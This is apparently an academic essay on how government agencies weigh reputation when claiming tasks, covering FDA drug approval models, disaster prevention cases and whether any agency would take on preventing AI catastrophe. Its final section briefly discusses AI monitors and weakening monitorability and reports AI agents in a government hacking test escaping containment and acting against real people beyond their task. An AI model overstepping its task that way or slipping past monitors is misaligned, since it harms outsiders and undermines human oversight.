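According to Maor, Busuioc and Martin Lodge argued in 2017 that an agency's response to criticism depends on what it regards as its core reputation. The other studies suggest a broader pattern, although none of them states it in this form. An agency that is weak at a task tends to work harder at it if the task is core, and to avoid it otherwise. The FDA sent warning letters faster when the press accused it of failing consumers, and FEMA rebuilt itself around hurricanes after Andrew. But FEMA kept out of counterterrorism after Giuffrida's failure, and the Israeli regulator said little about matters outside its jurisdiction.

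This would explain why incompetence alone does not reliably predict which tasks an agency will avoid. An agency cannot easily abandon a core task it does badly, because its audiences will blame it either way and it has no other claim to their support. But it can drop a marginal task it does badly and lose very little.

Several cases do not fit this pattern. FEMA was weak in counterterrorism but pursued it because its director, Giuffrida, wanted to be important in national security. The Interstate Commerce Commission tried to shed a core task it was failing at. The FDA claimed authority over human cloning, which was far from its usual work. Maor's model can explain that claim only if a strong enough threat can outweigh an agency's tendency to stay close to its core work. The pattern also does not cover Strategic Command, which wanted to give up a marginal task it was good at.

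Criticism can draw an agency beyond its usual duties even when it is defending its core. According to Rimkutė, officials acknowledged that during the glyphosate dispute they had gone beyond their legally mandated daily work and joined political debates to calm them. Verhoest and colleagues note that research on bureaucratic reputation consists largely of case studies of single regulatory agencies. An agency that instead pays benefits or runs laboratories may face less criticism and so feel less pressure to fix its weaknesses.

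The harder problem is deciding which tasks are core. If a researcher decides after seeing which tasks the agency worked on, the pattern will always hold. The researcher has to decide beforehand, using evidence such as the agency's statute, its budget and what its audiences expect, and this evidence can conflict. In 1992 most Americans who had heard of FEMA would have said that its job was to help after hurricanes. But 1,900 of its 3,000 full-time employees held security clearances, and some of them would have described its job differently.

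## Weighing the reputational gain and loss from a new task

An agency's response to a task depends on the possible credit and damage, which vary widely between tasks, as well as on whether the task is core. The agency also has to decide when to commit. Carpenter has modeled this kind of decision mathematically for drug approval, where the FDA must repeatedly choose between acting now and waiting to learn more.

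### Why a drug regulator waits

Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, models a regulator that wants to keep its reputation for protecting consumers. A company submits a drug, and the regulator knows how well it works but not how dangerous it is, meaning how many people it would harm in a given period. The regulator learns from trials in which each patient either comes to harm or doesn't. The harm it has observed by time t is

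X(t) = μt + σz(t),

where μ is the drug's true danger and σz(t) is random noise, which can make a safe drug look bad for a while or a bad one look safe.

The regulator starts with a belief about new drugs in general and updates it by Bayes' rule as results come in. If s is the variance of its initial belief about the danger, the variance after time t is

S(t) = 1 / (1/s + t/σ²).

Suppose that s and σ² are both 4 and time is in years. The variance falls from 4 to 2 in the first year, to 1.33 in the second and to 1 in the third, so the regulator learns less from each extra year of waiting.

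Real regulators can withdraw a drug they have approved, but Carpenter assumes that this does not help their reputation, because people who hear of a recall conclude that the approval was a mistake. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) add in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* that a quick recall might even worsen the damage, since it implicitly admits the error. In the model, the regulator therefore treats approval as final and expects the drug's danger to harm its reputation from then on.

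The safest course would be to approve nothing, but patients, companies and politicians want new drugs and press the agency when it delays. Carpenter represents this pressure as a payoff from approval, A, which rises with the number of patients, the number of other people who will lobby for each patient, and how much the drug adds to existing treatments.

Suppose A is 200 and the regulator discounts the future at 5 percent a year. If it knew the danger exactly, it would approve any drug with a danger below 0.05 × 200, or 10. But a regulator that is still learning should not approve a drug just because its best estimate is 9, since a few more months of trials might raise the estimate to 12. The regulator starts with a stricter limit, relaxes it toward 10 as the estimate becomes more certain, and approves the drug when the estimated danger falls to the limit.

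It follows that very quick approvals should be rare. Some drugs will never win approval, even if the regulator never formally rejects them. The regulator should approve a drug sooner if more people are demanding it.

### Pressure from patients and the press

Carpenter tested the effect of public pressure in a 2002 article on patient groups, the media and FDA review times. According to *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of the research, he found that the FDA approved drugs faster for diseases that received more media attention and had wealthier advocacy groups. He argued that this was because delay harmed the agency more in these cases.

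*Prying the lid off the FDA* (Harvard Gazette, 2002) gives the example of asthma drugs, which took longer to approve than arthritis drugs although asthma caused more deaths and hospital stays. Arthritis patients tended to be older, richer and more politically active. But the study also found faster approval for diseases that kept people in the hospital longer, so medical need mattered too. Since journalists write more about serious diseases, some of the apparent effect of media coverage could be due to medical need that hospital stays don't measure.

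Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues measure a disease's coverage in The Washington Post up to the time a company submitted its drug, so the approval could not have caused the coverage. However, this measure doesn't separate the influence of journalists from that of the patient groups that win their attention.

That paper is mainly about why large companies get faster approvals, and it uses data on 766 drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000. After 15 months of review, the FDA had approved more than 40 percent of the drugs from the largest companies and 15 percent of those from small ones. Carpenter and colleagues attribute up to 70 percent of the advantage to two causes that the model predicts. The FDA was more familiar with large companies, and it favored the first drugs for a disease. A company with about six more past submissions than another could expect approval about three months sooner.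 The researchers found no consistent sign that political clout helped.

The effect of familiarity supports the part of the model about learning, but it is weak evidence about reputation, because a regulator that cared only about patients' health would also need less time to judge a company it knew well. The advantage of early drugs is better evidence about reputation. After the FDA approved AZT for AIDS in 1987, it took longer to approve later AIDS drugs that were arguably better, at least until 1992. This makes sense if patients who already have a treatment put less pressure on the agency, and it is harder to explain by concern for health alone.

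Congress can also change how long the FDA takes to review drugs. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003), in *Approval Times for New Drugs*, studied 843 applications and found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional FDA staff. A 1992 law, which came with deadlines for decisions, let the agency charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers. The median review time fell from 26.6 months before that law to 9.9 months after another law in 2012, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*. Pressure over particular diseases is unlikely to explain such a large drop across all new drugs.

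Deadlines make delay more damaging to an agency, whatever the trials have shown. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports a study by Carpenter and others in which drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline were up to seven times more likely to later need a "black box" warning, the agency's most serious warning. The researchers checked several signs that these drugs had been riskier from the start and found none. Pressure to decide quickly can therefore lead an agency to make the errors it was waiting to avoid.

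### When a new task is worth the risk

Deciding whether to claim a task is like deciding whether to approve a drug. An agency can't easily take back a public claim, but staying silent also harms it, and outsiders can increase that harm. The size of the possible loss matters too. Ting (2002), in *A Theory of Jurisdictional Assignments in Bureaucracies*, objects to Wilson's argument that agencies resist new tasks because each brings new chances to fail. One can't predict whether an agency will resist without knowing what happens to it if it fails.

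A simple model illustrates the tradeoff, though neither Carpenter nor Maor uses it. An agency decides once whether to claim a task, and its chance of success is p. If it succeeds and gets the credit, its reputation gains G points, and if it fails, it loses L points. If it stays out, it can expect B points of blame, which depends on the chance that something goes wrong and how far people would hold the agency responsible.

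On average, claiming the task is worth pG − (1 − p)L, and staying out is worth −B. The agency should claim the task if

pG − (1 − p)L ≥ −B,

which is the same as

p ≥ (L − B) / (G + L).

| Situation | G | L | B | Lowest p at which claiming pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary new task | 2 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| Same task after a public warning | 2 | 10 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Narrow task | 2 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
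| Success that nobody notices | 0 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.96 |

In the ordinary case, an agency with a 70 percent chance of success should decline the task, even though it would probably do it well. Its reluctance doesn't show that it is incompetent or that it thinks it is.

After a public warning, an agency needs only a 50 percent chance of success to justify claiming the task, though it is no better at the task than before. Either of Maor's triggers for a jurisdictional claim could have this effect. An agency with a 60 percent chance of success, which had good reason to hesitate before the warning, would now claim the task and would fail four times in ten.

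Narrowing the task lowers the bar almost as much because the agency has less to lose. The FDA did something like this with its limited rule on human tissue. But a narrower task may also earn less credit. If G falls to 1, the bar for the narrow task rises from 0.52 to 0.65.

If nobody notices success, as often happens with prevention, the agency's only reason to claim the task is to escape blame for staying out, so it has to be almost certain that it won't fail. A public warning can still persuade it to take the task on, since raising B to 4 lowers the required probability of success from 0.96 to 0.60.

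In this example, blame for staying out affects the agency's decision more than credit for success, because the agency is blamed whenever it stays out but gets credit only if it succeeds. For the ordinary task, 2 more points of blame lower the threshold for taking it on to 0.63, while 2 more points of credit lower it only to 0.69.

### Divided agencies and unknown odds

The example treats the agency as a single person. In Pharmaceutical Executive's *Science and Politics at the FDA* (2010), Carpenter called this a common misconception in the drug industry and described sharp disagreements inside the FDA. People in an agency may also have different stakes. A director who expects to leave before any failure comes to light might count only half of the loss. This would lower the bar for the ordinary task from 0.80 to 0.66, so the director would claim some tasks that career staff would rather avoid.

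Carpenter also said that FDA officials usually want authority when they think they can use it to improve public health. The example leaves out this motive. Officials who care about the results themselves would accept worse odds than the formula allows.

An agency with several audiences could in principle add up their reactions. Suppose the public would impose 4 points of blame for staying out, but gratitude from the companies the agency regulates would offset 2 of them. B is then 2, and the threshold for the ordinary task is 0.67. Adding up reactions fails if the audiences disagree about what counts as success, as Carpenter and Krause would expect. The agency then faces a different p for each audience, and its choice depends on whose opinion it cares about most.

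The least realistic assumption is that the agency knows its odds. Suppose it thinks that p is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3. After a public warning, the average of 0.6 is high enough to justify claiming the task, because claiming yields −2.8 points on average and staying out yields −4. But if a small trial could reveal p, the agency would claim the task only if p were 0.9, and its average result would improve to −1.6. It should therefore run the trial first if the trial, including any extra blame for the delay, reduces its result by less than 1.2 points.

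This is the value of waiting in Carpenter's model of drug approval, and it is another reason for the small trials he describes in the Post Office. An agency that looks timid may only be testing whether it can do the job.

But waiting helps only if it produces useful evidence. Drug companies have to run trials, but nobody has to test whether an agency can do a job it hasn't taken on. Some evidence may also come from rare, dramatic events. Carpenter and Grimmer (2007), in *Dynamic Stochastic Learning in Regulatory Optimization*, show that a regulator can make more errors when it has to learn from such events as well as from a steady flow of data.

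Finally, an agency may be able to share a task. In *Turf Wars*, Herrera and Ting model an agency that controls an issue and can let other agencies work on it. Together the agencies get more done, but they also compete for a fixed prize. If a partner took half the credit for the ordinary task and none of the blame, an agency with an 80 percent chance of success on its own should share only if sharing raised the chance above 87 percent. National police forces seem to have made a similar judgment about Europol.

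### How a new task affects the old ones

The formula also treats a new task as separate from the agency's other work. The economists Mathias Dewatripont, Ian Jewitt and Jean Tirole questioned this in a 1999 article on career concerns in government agencies. They found that officials who work hard to convince outsiders they are talented put in less total effort when they have more tasks.

In a simple version of the model, the result of each task is the sum of talent, effort and luck, and talent and luck vary by the same amount. If an official has one task and the result is better than expected, outsiders raise their estimate of the official's talent by half of the surprise. With two tasks, outsiders have two results to judge by, and a surprise in either one raises their estimate by only a third of the surprise, so an extra hour of work on either task does less for the official's reputation.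 The same reasoning favors clear missions, because outsiders learn less from a result if they don't know what the agency was trying to achieve.

A new task can therefore damage an agency's reputation even if it goes well. Suppose it makes failure at the agency's core task 5 percentage points more likely, and such a failure would leave the agency 20 points worse off than success. This adds an expected loss of 1 point and raises the probability of success needed to justify taking on the ordinary task from 0.80 to 0.88. A new agency with no other work would not face this added loss.

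Ting reaches a different conclusion about combining tasks because in his model a legislature provides the rewards. The legislature wants two tasks done but can't see how hard agencies work. It can give both tasks to one agency or create a separate agency for each. It then sets budgets and promises rewards for success, such as lighter oversight or more generous funding later.

Separate agencies are better if an agency would care more about one of the tasks than the legislature does. An agency with both tasks and a single budget could take money from the other task to pay for the one it prefers. Ting gives the example of air support for ground troops. The US Air Force has traditionally preferred to hit targets farther from the battle, so it might neglect air support if it ran all military aircraft. The Army and the Marine Corps are less likely to neglect it because they have troops on the ground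 to protect.

Ting finds that the legislature should give both tasks to one agency if the agency cares less about each of them than the legislature does. Suppose an agency values success a quarter as much as the legislature does, and achieving a chance of success φ costs φ². The legislature would like a 50 percent chance of success, but the agency would choose 12.5 percent. If each task had its own agency, the best reward for the legislature to offer would raise this to about 21 percent. With both tasks in one agency, the legislature can do better by paying a bonus for succeeding at both, because the bonus makes effort on each task more worthwhile.

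An agency's reluctance to take on a task may not stop the legislature from assigning it, and may even help explain why the legislature adds the task to the agency's existing work. The agency can still do the task badly. If the agency dislikes the task strongly enough, the legislature finds no reward worth the cost and gives it no money for the task.

Ting also suggests why even a budget-maximizing agency might resist a new task. The legislature combines tasks to get more for its money, partly by giving the agency smaller rewards. The FBI's long refusal of drug work is therefore weaker evidence against Niskanen than it first appears. Hoover could have refused because he expected Congress to demand more in return, even if he wasn't worried about the bureau's reputation. To separate the two motives, a researcher could check whether agencies resist a task more when its failures would be public,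 even when the money and oversight are the same.

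## Earning a reputation for preventing disasters

An agency that prevents a disaster has little to show for it, because its audiences can't easily tell skill from luck.

In *Bureaucracy*, Wilson separates an agency's outputs (what its staff do each day) from its outcomes (what changes in the world as a result). Managers at the Social Security Administration can observe both, because they can watch a clerk process a claim and check that the pension has arrived. A police chief can observe neither very well, since officers patrol alone and crime depends on much besides policing. Generals in wartime can't watch every soldier but do find out who won the battle, while in peacetime they can watch soldiers train but can't tell whether the training would win a war.

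Like officers in a peacetime army, the managers of an agency that guards against rare disasters usually can't see what its work achieves, so they control how people work. Wilson calls such agencies procedural. A war or a disaster tests all their procedures at once. Wilson was writing about managers, but legislators and the public usually know even less about what an agency's work achieves.

Years without a disaster build trust in an agency slowly. Suppose people think an agency is equally likely to be good or poor, and a disaster happens in 1 percent of years under a good agency and 3 percent under a poor one. Ten years without a disaster would raise the probability that the agency is good from 50 percent to only 55 percent, while a disaster in the first year would lower it to 25 percent. Starting from 50 percent, the agency would need about 108 years without a disaster to reach 90 percent.

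### The elixir and thalidomide

In *Reputation and Power*, Carpenter treats the FDA's reputation for competence and vigilance as the main source of its power over drug companies. Two drug disasters, one in the United States and one mostly abroad, did much to build that reputation.

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that doctors already prescribed as tablets and powder to treat infections. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. No law required the company to test whether the mixture was safe, and it had not done so. The mixture killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The FDA could seize the product only because the company had labeled it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, when it had none. Nearly all the agency's inspectors searched for the bottles,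 and they recovered most of what the company had made.

A bill to strengthen the 1906 drug law had been stuck in Congress since 1933. In June 1938 Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it.

The deaths strengthened the FDA's case instead of discrediting the agency, because people could see that it had lacked the power to require tests. Patients had taken the tablets without dying in this way, so the solvent was clearly to blame, and feeding the mixture to a few animals would have exposed the danger. The deaths were good evidence for requiring tests, but much weaker evidence that the FDA would judge the results well.

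Thalidomide seemed to supply that evidence. In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell the sedative, which was already popular in West Germany. The FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier. Under the 1938 law a drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the agency objected, so Kelsey kept restarting the 60 days by finding the application incomplete. At first she thought its evidence was poor. In early 1961 she read a British report of nerve damage in patients who took the drug, and she then asked for proof that it was safe in pregnancy. That November a German doctor linked the drug to babies being born with missing or shortened limbs. Merrell withdrew the application in March 1962.

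Thalidomide harmed roughly 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, where Merrell had given samples to more than a thousand doctors. In July 1962 The Washington Post put Kelsey on its front page as a heroine, and President Kennedy gave her a medal in August. Senator Estes Kefauver had been struggling to pass a bill largely about drug prices, and in October Congress passed a very different version. It required companies to show that a new drug was effective as well as safe, made them wait for the FDA's approval, and gave the agency more control over trials.

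Kelsey received this credit because Americans could compare their country with others that had not delayed the drug. West Germany and Britain had similar doctors and patients, and Americans could see in photographs what her delay had prevented. An agency can't produce such a comparison itself, and this one existed only because thousands of families elsewhere had suffered the disaster.

Even so, the comparison proved less than people thought. Kelsey had not predicted the birth defects, and an official who was slow with every application would also have kept thalidomide out. The best sign that skill played a part is that she asked about pregnancy before the news came from Germany. The new law also went well beyond what the case had shown by requiring proof of effectiveness. That requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked as a sedative.

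### What a protector's reputation can cost

Henry Miller, who worked at the FDA for about fifteen years, thinks a reputation for preventing disasters encourages bad decisions. In *Drug Kingpin*, a 2010 review of Carpenter's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Miller points out that regulators can err by approving a harmful drug or by holding back a good one. The first error brings hearings and angry headlines and can end a career, while the second usually goes unnoticed, so officials protect themselves by delaying or refusing approval. Like Niskanen, Miller also believes that officials want bigger budgets and more responsibilities.

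But people harmed by a delay sometimes notice it. In *Making Policy Public*, Moffitt quotes an AIDS activist who told an FDA committee in 1991 that patients were dying because of the agency's inefficiency. These patients knew which drug they wanted and who was withholding it. Comparisons with other countries can also count against a cautious regulator. In the 1970s, the pharmacologist William Wardell drew attention to useful drugs that British patients could get years before Americans. Miller's argument works best for drugs that few people have heard of or patients who never learn that a treatment could have helped them.

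Miller cites the rising cost of drug development and the larger number of trials and patients in each application as evidence of growing caution. Those trends could also reflect diseases that are harder to treat or more complicated drugs. But Carpenter, too, regards the FDA's reputation as a constraint as well as a source of power. People who expect the agency to catch every dangerous drug will judge it harshly when it misses one.

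### The epidemic that never came

In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a flu virus that seemed related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. David Sencer, head of what is now the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), recommended vaccinating the whole country because a pandemic might arrive by the fall and making enough vaccine would take months. He argued that the government could tolerate wasted money better than avoidable deaths. President Ford announced the campaign in March, and Congress provided $135 million.

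Vaccination began on October 1 and reached more than 40 million people, about a fifth of the population. Within two weeks three elderly people died after getting their shots at the same Pittsburgh clinic. Nobody found evidence that the vaccine was responsible, but several states paused the campaign. In December the government suspended it after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. Researchers later estimated that the vaccine had caused about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 400 in all. The virus never spread beyond Fort Dix, and Sencer lost his job early the next year.

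This time the comparison hurt the agency. If the entire country had received the vaccine, the CDC could have said that it had stopped a pandemic. But no pandemic appeared among the four in five Americans who went unvaccinated, or in other countries, which had not vaccinated their whole populations. The campaign's harms, in contrast, fell on identifiable people.

The decision may still have been reasonable when Sencer made it. The 1957 flu pandemic killed at least 70,000 Americans, so even a 1 percent chance of another like it would mean 700 expected deaths. The better criticism is that officials could have made the vaccine and stored it until the virus appeared somewhere else. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who studied the affair for the next health secretary, faulted them for deciding at the same time to make the vaccine and to give it to everyone. Waiting would have risked a slower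 response, but it would also have given officials useful information, much as further trials do in Carpenter's model of drug approval.

The damage to the CDC does not seem to have lasted, since Americans rated it far above the Internal Revenue Service in the 2013 survey. One unnecessary campaign may hurt an agency less if it also investigates outbreaks every year and can show people what it found.

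### Do voters reward preparation?

An agency's political superiors may have little reason to value prevention either. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra 2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in US counties from 1988 to 2004, allowing for lasting differences between counties and for national swings. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote. Nationally, that is roughly $27,000 in relief for each extra vote. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defenses and emergency planning, had no detectable effect on votes.

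Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on disaster preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. Yet from 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief. The $7 and $15 figures are averages. An extra dollar would probably have prevented less damage, because the government is likely to fund the most urgent projects first.

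Voters may ignore preparedness because they can't see what a disaster would have done without it. Healy and Malhotra offer this as one explanation but do not test it directly. They found that voters rewarded only relief paid to individuals, and not relief such as clearing debris, even though that is easy to see. Voters may therefore reward relief more than preparedness partly because they like receiving money. Almost all preparedness spending goes to shared projects, so the data can't show whether voters would reward it if it were paid to individuals.

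A disaster can make people value prevention for a while. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008 only 2 percent of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The questions differed slightly, but that is unlikely to explain such a large fall.

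Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't care about prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69 percent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20 percent wanted the opposite. Respondents also judged imaginary governors running for reelection, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programs to spend more on prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention won a governor 3.3 times as much extra support as spending more on relief.

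People may say such things in surveys without acting on them, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at state ballots. Voters approved 82 percent of the natural disaster prevention measures that legislatures referred to them, compared with 75 percent of all measures that legislatures referred. There were only 11 disaster prevention measures, and supporters had held some of the votes soon after a disaster. Still, the results suggest that voters are not generally indifferent to prevention.

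The two studies can both be right if voters would reward prevention but rarely hear about it. Voters in real elections have to find out what an official did to prepare, whereas the survey respondents were told. But respondents learned only that a governor had spent the money, not whether the spending had made anyone safer. An agency could earn the same credit by publicizing its efforts, even if they achieved nothing.

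### Technical skill and fair procedure

An agency that can't show which disasters it has prevented can cite the skill of its staff, but this is good evidence only if outsiders can check their work. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission was in charge of developing American nuclear power. According to Moffitt, it privately consulted better-informed outsiders when its own knowledge ran short, and secrecy let it hide how unsure it was about reactor safety. Senator Mike Mansfield made a similar complaint about the Central Intelligence Agency in 1956. He warned that if Congress accepted secrecy for its own sake, it could not know whether the country had a very good intelligence service or a very poor one.

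Fair procedure is easier to observe than a prevented disaster, since outsiders can see whether an agency published its reasons and heard the people affected. Following a procedure carefully shows that officials are honest and diligent, but the steps may do no good. It becomes evidence of competence when someone has shown that the steps improve results. For example, the finding that drugs approved just before a deadline caused more safety problems suggests that giving reviewers enough time makes patients safer.

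### Near misses and tests

An agency can build a record sooner from near misses than from disasters because near misses happen more often. In the earlier example, suppose that a near miss occurs in 10 percent of years under a good agency and 30 percent under a poor one. Ten years without one would raise the probability that the agency is good from 50 percent to about 93 percent. This inference holds only if people hear about every near miss. An agency that looks harder for near misses will find more of them and may seem worse than one that doesn't look, so officials who worry about their reputation have a reason not to look.

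Aviation partly avoids this problem by having a separate agency collect safety reports. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and air traffic controllers on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish them. The reports are useful for finding hazards, but they are a poor measure of safety because they are voluntary. More reports could mean that flying has become more dangerous or that pilots have become more willing to report.

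An agency can also test its own ability to prevent disasters. In 2015 a leak revealed that undercover testers had smuggled mock explosives or banned weapons past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Healy and Malhotra mention airport security as a kind of prevention that voters notice, and millions of passengers saw the screeners at work every day. The tests showed that screening could look thorough and still miss almost everything the testers carried. They measured competence directly, though only against the methods the testers tried.

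Publishing a test's questions can spoil the test. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, which measures what American students know, has a good reputation partly because teachers can't prepare students for its questions. Moffitt says officials objected in 2002 to a law that made the questions easier to see. One warned that the assessment could not continue if someone put all the test booklets online. Testers may therefore have to publish results but keep the questions secret, which means the public has to trust them. That trust is easier to justify if the testers do not work for the agency whose performance they are measuring.

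Outsiders can also repeat an agency's work. Miller describes a trial between 1992 and 1994 in which the FDA paid the Mitre Corporation, a nonprofit consultancy, to review five applications for changes to drugs. Mitre reached the same recommendation as the agency every time, though five cases are very few and both reviewers could have made the same mistakes. Miller took the result as evidence that someone else could do part of the job quickly and cheaply, which counts against the FDA's reputational uniqueness.

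### Borrowing the reputation of outside experts

The FDA also asks committees of outside experts for advice, often in public. The Institute of Medicine's *Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (1992) records that the agency set up the system both to get technical help and to make its decisions more credible. These aims can conflict, because an agency that mainly wants credibility has a reason to choose experts who will agree with it.

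In a 2010 article, Moffitt examined how the FDA uses its advisory committees to promote its reputation. Her later book explains why an agency might welcome advice that exposes it to criticism. The FDA relies on companies for data and on doctors and patients to use drugs carefully, so it has to learn from people it doesn't control and get information to them. Before the FDA approved Lotronex, nobody knew whether the drug could cause a serious bowel condition. After approval, the FDA knew more about the risks and used public meetings to publicize them.

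Moffitt also studied drug approvals from 1986 to 2009. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Benefits of Public Advisory Committees at the FDA*, the agency was substantially more likely to consult a committee about innovative drugs whose effects might be uncertain. An agency that wanted only praise would have been more likely to bring easy cases. Drugs reviewed by committee members without conflicts of interest had far fewer later safety problems. The sample was small, and conflicts may be more common in fields where the drugs are riskier anyway. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports the objection that excluding experts with financial ties would remove many of the best-qualified people.

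*Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024) provides better evidence that the discussion itself helps. It used meeting transcripts and a statistical model of how members learn from one another, and found that deliberation made decisions significantly more accurate. If the model is right, the experts contribute competence as well as prestige.

But the FDA decides which drugs to send to a committee and does not have to follow the advice. *More Transparency Might Bolster Trust in FDA Advisory Committees* covers 482 new drugs, of which only 114 went to a committee before approval, and such reviews had become unusual by 2021. The agency approved a median of one drug a year against a committee's vote. The Cancer Prevention and Treatment Fund complains in *The FDA Commissioner Is Missing the Point of Advisory Committees* that some members seem not to have read most of the material,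 and that the FDA sometimes appears to pick members who will give the answer it wants. The agency would benefit from the reputations of such a committee's members but gain little from their knowledge.

Even a serious public review may not protect an agency from criticism if a drug later causes harm. A committee discussed the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 and 2001, and at the second meeting members debated whether it caused heart attacks and strokes. After the manufacturer withdrew the drug in 2004 because of those risks, Senator Charles Grassley accused the FDA of being too close to drug companies and called for more openness, although the committee's meetings had been open to the public.

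## Whether any agency will claim the task of preventing AI catastrophe

One can argue that no agency will volunteer to prevent an AI catastrophe, because agencies weigh their reputations when they choose tasks. No agency has a record of preventing such a catastrophe, so none can credibly claim to be competent at it. An agency that took on the task would have trouble proving that it had prevented anything, and hardly anyone would notice if it succeeded. Everyone would notice a failure, so the agency would be risking its existing reputation for credit it would probably never get.

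### How much reputation decides

The most convincing evidence that agencies weigh their reputations comes from cases where little else about the task changed. National border officials, for example, liked working with Frontex but objected to a plan that would have made it a competitor.

For the argument to hold, reputation would also have to outweigh everything else officials care about. Carpenter has said that FDA officials usually want authority when they think they can use it to improve public health. An official who believes that AI could kill millions of people has an even stronger reason to want authority over it. The agency must be free to refuse the task as well. The FBI was free to refuse drug cases until 1982, when the attorney general assigned them to it.

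Concern for reputation also gives an agency too little reason to prepare for very large disasters, because the agency can lose nothing more once it has been abolished. Suppose a disaster with a thousand deaths would be enough to make Congress abolish the agency. A disaster with a million deaths would do the agency no more harm, though it would kill a thousand times as many people. If the larger disaster were also much less likely, an agency that cared only about its reputation would give it little attention. Such an agency might still accept the task of preventing AI catastrophe, but it would probably concentrate on smaller and more frequent accidents, as FEMA did with hurricanes and floods.

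### The state of the science

An agency's reputation for competence can be better or worse than it deserves. The argument requires only that no agency could convince its audiences that it could prevent an AI catastrophe. In late 2026, however, there was also good reason to doubt that anyone had the ability to do so.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests and studies frontier AI for the government, briefed Prime Minister Andy Burnham on AI's risks in a letter of November 29 (AI Security Institute, 2026). The institute wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). It also believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than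 people's ability to oversee and control it.

Developers can't guarantee that an AI agent will behave as they intend, so they use monitors to catch it when it doesn't. The monitor is often another AI model, which reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and can block an action before it does harm. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that in UK AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models, many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

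In a May report based on 25 expert interviews, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the institute had warned that oversight might erode. The later tests checked that forecast, so they are harder to dismiss as a selection of alarming results.

A body that studies AI risk could still benefit from finding a lot of it, but it is harder to see what the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gained from reporting its own failure. In August 2026 this specialized government tester disclosed that it had failed to contain the AI agents in one of its hacking tests. The agents had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what their task called for. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that testers had given the agents internet access to imitate the tools a real attacker would have. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests.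 By October it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and resumed most of its work.

Another obstacle is that AI safety is hard to measure. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) argues that better tools for evaluating the safety of advanced AI are urgently needed. Without them, an agency that made AI safer would struggle to prove it, even to experts.

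### Skills that agencies already have

Several agencies are nevertheless good at parts of the task. By December 2025, UK AISI had spent two years testing AI systems in areas such as computer security, biology, chemistry and the ability to act on their own, according to the British government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, also tests models. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks and protects codes for the US government, has long experience with hacking. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, can judge whether a model's answer would help someone build one.

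The government can also use outside expertise. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centers to check the government's assessments of frontier models. It names MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a center run by Mitre, the company that once reviewed drug applications for the FDA. These centers already do AI and security work for the agencies concerned, and they don't depend on money from AI developers.

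These skills are more useful against people who misuse a model than against a model that escapes human control. Nuclear experts can recognize a dangerous answer because they know how weapons work. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how a much more capable AI system would behave if people could no longer correct it. The claim that no agency is competent is therefore overstated for weapons and hacking, but nearly right for loss of control.

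An agency that is good at finding a danger may be unable to remove it. UK AISI can show that a model's safeguards fail, but the developer has to repair them, and for some problems nobody knows how.

Secrecy can also keep a skilled agency from earning a reputation for its skill. The Federation of American Scientists objects that a 2026 executive order lets the NSA's director both set a classified standard for models' hacking ability and decide which models meet it. If nobody outside the agency can catch errors, the public has little basis for trusting the results. The NSA's superiors may still trust the results, and they may be the audience that matters most to an intelligence agency.

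### Approving AI models as the FDA approves drugs

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) ask whether approval regulation would suit frontier AI. They define it as a system in which a company must test a product before taking a step such as selling it, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow that step.

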